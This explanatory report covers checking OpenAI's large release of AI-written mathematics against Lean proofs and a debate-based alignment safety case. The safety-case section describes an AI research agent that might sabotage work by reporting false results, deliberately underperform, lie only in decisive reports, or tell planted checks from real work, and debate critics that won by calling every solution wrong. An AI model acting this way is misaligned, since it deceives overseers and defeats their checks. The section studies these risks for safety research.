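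A correct formal statement doesn't show that the written proof is right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, along with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. In one lemma, the paper's estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. Another estimate has a different form and proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution. Readers can probably rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, but they can't rely on it to check a lemma they want to reuse from the paper.

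Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. Their result concerns the worst possible texts, so it doesn't rule out translating an ordinary paper.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, nearly all produced by one unreleased model. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to company notes cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. A program has checked the results with Lean proofs, while the others depend on the model's own checking and whatever review OpenAI gave them.

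OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. It is unclear who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that the withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs.

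The Lean proofs don't show that the rest of the release is correct. A false result has no valid formal proof, so if the translations are faithful, every false result is among those without one. Suppose 10 of every 100 results are false and 42 have Lean proofs. Then 10 of the remaining 58, or 17%, are false. Someone who judged the unchecked results by the checked ones would underestimate how many are false.

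Outsiders have confirmed much less than the size of the release might suggest:

- **Some results with Lean proofs.** Anyone can run the published code, but then has to compare the statements. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, had a Lean certificate, but that it appeared no human had yet understood just about any of the proofs.
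- **The wording of some formal statements.** *What the Machine Invented* (2026) went through the results and judged several formal statements faithful. These judgments came from reading the files, not from compiling them. For one group of results, it found hundreds of Lean files that covered companion results and none for the main one.
- **The results without Lean proofs.** Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. This is an informed forecast, not a confirmation. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

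At the end of November, Infobae was still reporting the figures and reactions from October, and no outside group appears to have counted how many results have held up.

Zvi argues that the checking must have been good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. This is weak evidence if few people can read the papers. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one of them unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, which called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Unless someone settles whether that result is true, we can't tell from this verdict whether the model was a good checker.

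Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The failures matter for judging the successes, because the check's precision depends on how often the model is right. The company posed about 4,000 problems. If the model had written 400 correct proofs and 3,600 wrong ones, a check that accepted every correct proof and only 1% of wrong ones would let through 36 false results, or 8% of everything it accepted. If the model had instead declined to answer most of the problems it couldn't solve, far fewer false results would get through.

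Experts could measure the error rate directly by checking a random sample of the results without Lean proofs. If they checked 60 and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% were false. They would have to check the unreadable papers in the sample too, because the results in those papers could be the most likely to be wrong.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a safety case based on debate would need. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest and continues the training while the agent is in use. The argument makes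 four main assumptions, and the last two columns give an assessment of how far anyone can test them now.

| Assumption | Testable today? | What a test can and can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Partly | Researchers can match it against other versions of itself, but an agent that deliberately holds back may look as if it has reached its limit |
| An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest | Only on tasks with labels | Hidden labels can reveal false answers in mathematics, but not in research that nobody can check |
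| The agent won't become much less honest in use | Partly, and only during use | Spot checks and planted tasks can reveal a decline, if the agent can't tell them from real work |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | Yes, for ordinary errors | The company can insert false results and see whether later work exposes them, but random errors don't imitate sabotage |

The link between winning and honesty has the least support. Existing theorems prove it only for ideal debaters, arguments that don't depend on every one of their parts, and judges who are right about small claims. Wells and colleagues' critic learned to win by calling every solution wrong, and Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped confirming correct solutions. The safety case is about whether the agent's answers are honest, not whether its critic is, but these results show that a model can succeed in the game without being honest.

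Training can at best make an agent honest nearly all the time, so it matters how well the company using it can tolerate errors. If 1% of the agent's experimental reports are false and the company repeats every important experiment, the damage may be small. But if the agent lies only when a single report decides whether to release a dangerous system, a 1% error rate could still be dangerous, and a test of average honesty would probably miss the problem.

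Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and present it mainly as a guide to research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after developers have built it. In industries with a long record of safety cases, engineers use them from the design stage onwards to find and reduce hazards. For debate, that would mean deciding before training which tasks the judge can't assess reliably, and keeping the agent away from them.
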